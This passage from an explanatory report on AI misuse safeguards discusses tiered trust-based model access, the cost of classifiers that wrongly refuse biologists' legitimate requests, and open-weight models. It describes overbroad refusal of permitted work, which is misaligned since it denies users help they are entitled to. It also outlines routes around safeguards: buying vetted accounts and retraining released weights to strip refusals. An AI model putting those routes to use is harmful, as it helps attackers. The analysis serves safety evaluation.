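A company can also apply different safeguards to different groups of users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two versions of the same model. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. With the previous pair, only selected partners initially got Mythos, through Project Glasswing, according to *Behold Mythos!*. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra describes similar plans for less restrictive cyber safeguards through its Daybreak programme. The central claim of this approach, which the *Preparedness Framework* calls "Trust-based Access", is that the people who get the model won't use it to cause severe harm.

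Tiered access matches safeguards to the attackers expected in each group of users. The earlier break-even calculation shows why this can make sense. In that example, one request in 10,000 was malicious and the safeguard wrongly refused 1 per cent of harmless requests. It was worthwhile only if helping an attacker did at least 200 times as much harm as turning away an honest user. If only one in a million requests from vetted users is malicious, helping an attacker has to do at least 20,000 times as much harm for the same safeguard to be worthwhile.

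Safeguards may also hinder vetted users more, because their work involves asking about sensitive subjects. *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5 With Trust-Based AI Access* explains that Fable 5 passes certain requests about biology and other risky subjects to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi called the range of biology questions that trigger this "sometimes comically" broad. If a classifier wrongly refused 20 per cent of biologists' requests, a harmful answer would have to do at least 400,000 times as much expected damage as a wrongful refusal for the classifier to be worthwhile. In the earlier example, an answer about a biological weapon did £1 million of expected damage, so the classifier would still be worthwhile for vetted biologists if a wrongful refusal cost £1, but not if it cost £10.

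This calculation assumes that attackers in both groups are equally dangerous. But vetting for biology or cybersecurity work selects people with the skills an attacker needs. If attackers are 100 times rarer among vetted users but 100 times more likely to carry out the harm once they have an answer, the expected harm per user is the same in both groups.

The main objection to tiered access is that criminals can steal or buy accounts, and an employee of a trusted organisation can misuse one. If there are 10,000 vetted accounts and thieves take over one in 1,000 each year, ten attackers a year get the weaker safeguards. They are unlikely to be typical, since people who go to that trouble probably have a serious purpose. Attackers will also use whichever route is cheaper. If a vetted account costs $3,000 on the black market, raising the price of jailbreaking the public version from $5,000 to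 $50,000 makes no difference to anyone who can buy an account.

This risk would be hard to measure because testers can't legally steal accounts. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, experts have to estimate the effect of such illegal methods. OpenAI's framework lists identity checks and trusted customer relationships among the possible safeguards. It suggests testing whether trust-based access works by releasing the model to gradually larger groups and watching for abuse. This is reasonable for common misuse, where early cases provide a warning, but much less useful for an attack that someone needs to carry out only once.

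A company can still reduce the danger from a stolen account. It could relax only the safeguards that would block a customer's work, so that a network security firm gets no extra help with biology. It can also keep monitoring trusted accounts. There are fewer of these than ordinary accounts, so people can investigate each suspicious case more thoroughly.

### Models that anyone can download

None of these measures works once a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone can then run the model on their own computer, where the developer can't monitor conversations, ban users or patch a jailbreak. People can also train the model to stop refusing and share the altered copy. Clymer and colleagues' safety case includes the claim that safeguards will stay in place, based partly on evidence that nobody outside the company seems likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove them. That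 evidence doesn't apply to an open-weight model, because some outsiders have both.

In the earlier example, publishing an altered copy moves novices from the row with safeguards to the row without them, from 0.1 to one success a year. The developer can never reverse this because it can't recall the copies. Only one person needs the skill to remove the refusals, and novices can then use the altered model. A worst-case test, against someone who can retrain the model, is therefore also a realistic one. OpenAI's framework suggests including such retraining in tests of a model's abilities when the company plans to release the weights. Theft could put a closed model in the same position, which is why Anthropic's thresholds cover stolen weights as well as misuse of its products.

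Developers of open-weight models need a different kind of safety case. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* mentions two alternatives. A developer can argue that the model isn't capable enough to be dangerous even without safeguards, or rely on society becoming better prepared, for instance by protecting critical infrastructure against cyberattacks. In Clymer and colleagues' model, such preparation would reduce the damage from each successful attempt or the chance that an attempt succeeds.

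The risk that a closed model adds also depends on which open-weight models are available. If novices could download a model that gave them the same help, there would be one success a year even without the closed model, so the closed model would add none, however weak its safeguards. OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to find that lowering them didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge that it had done so, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.
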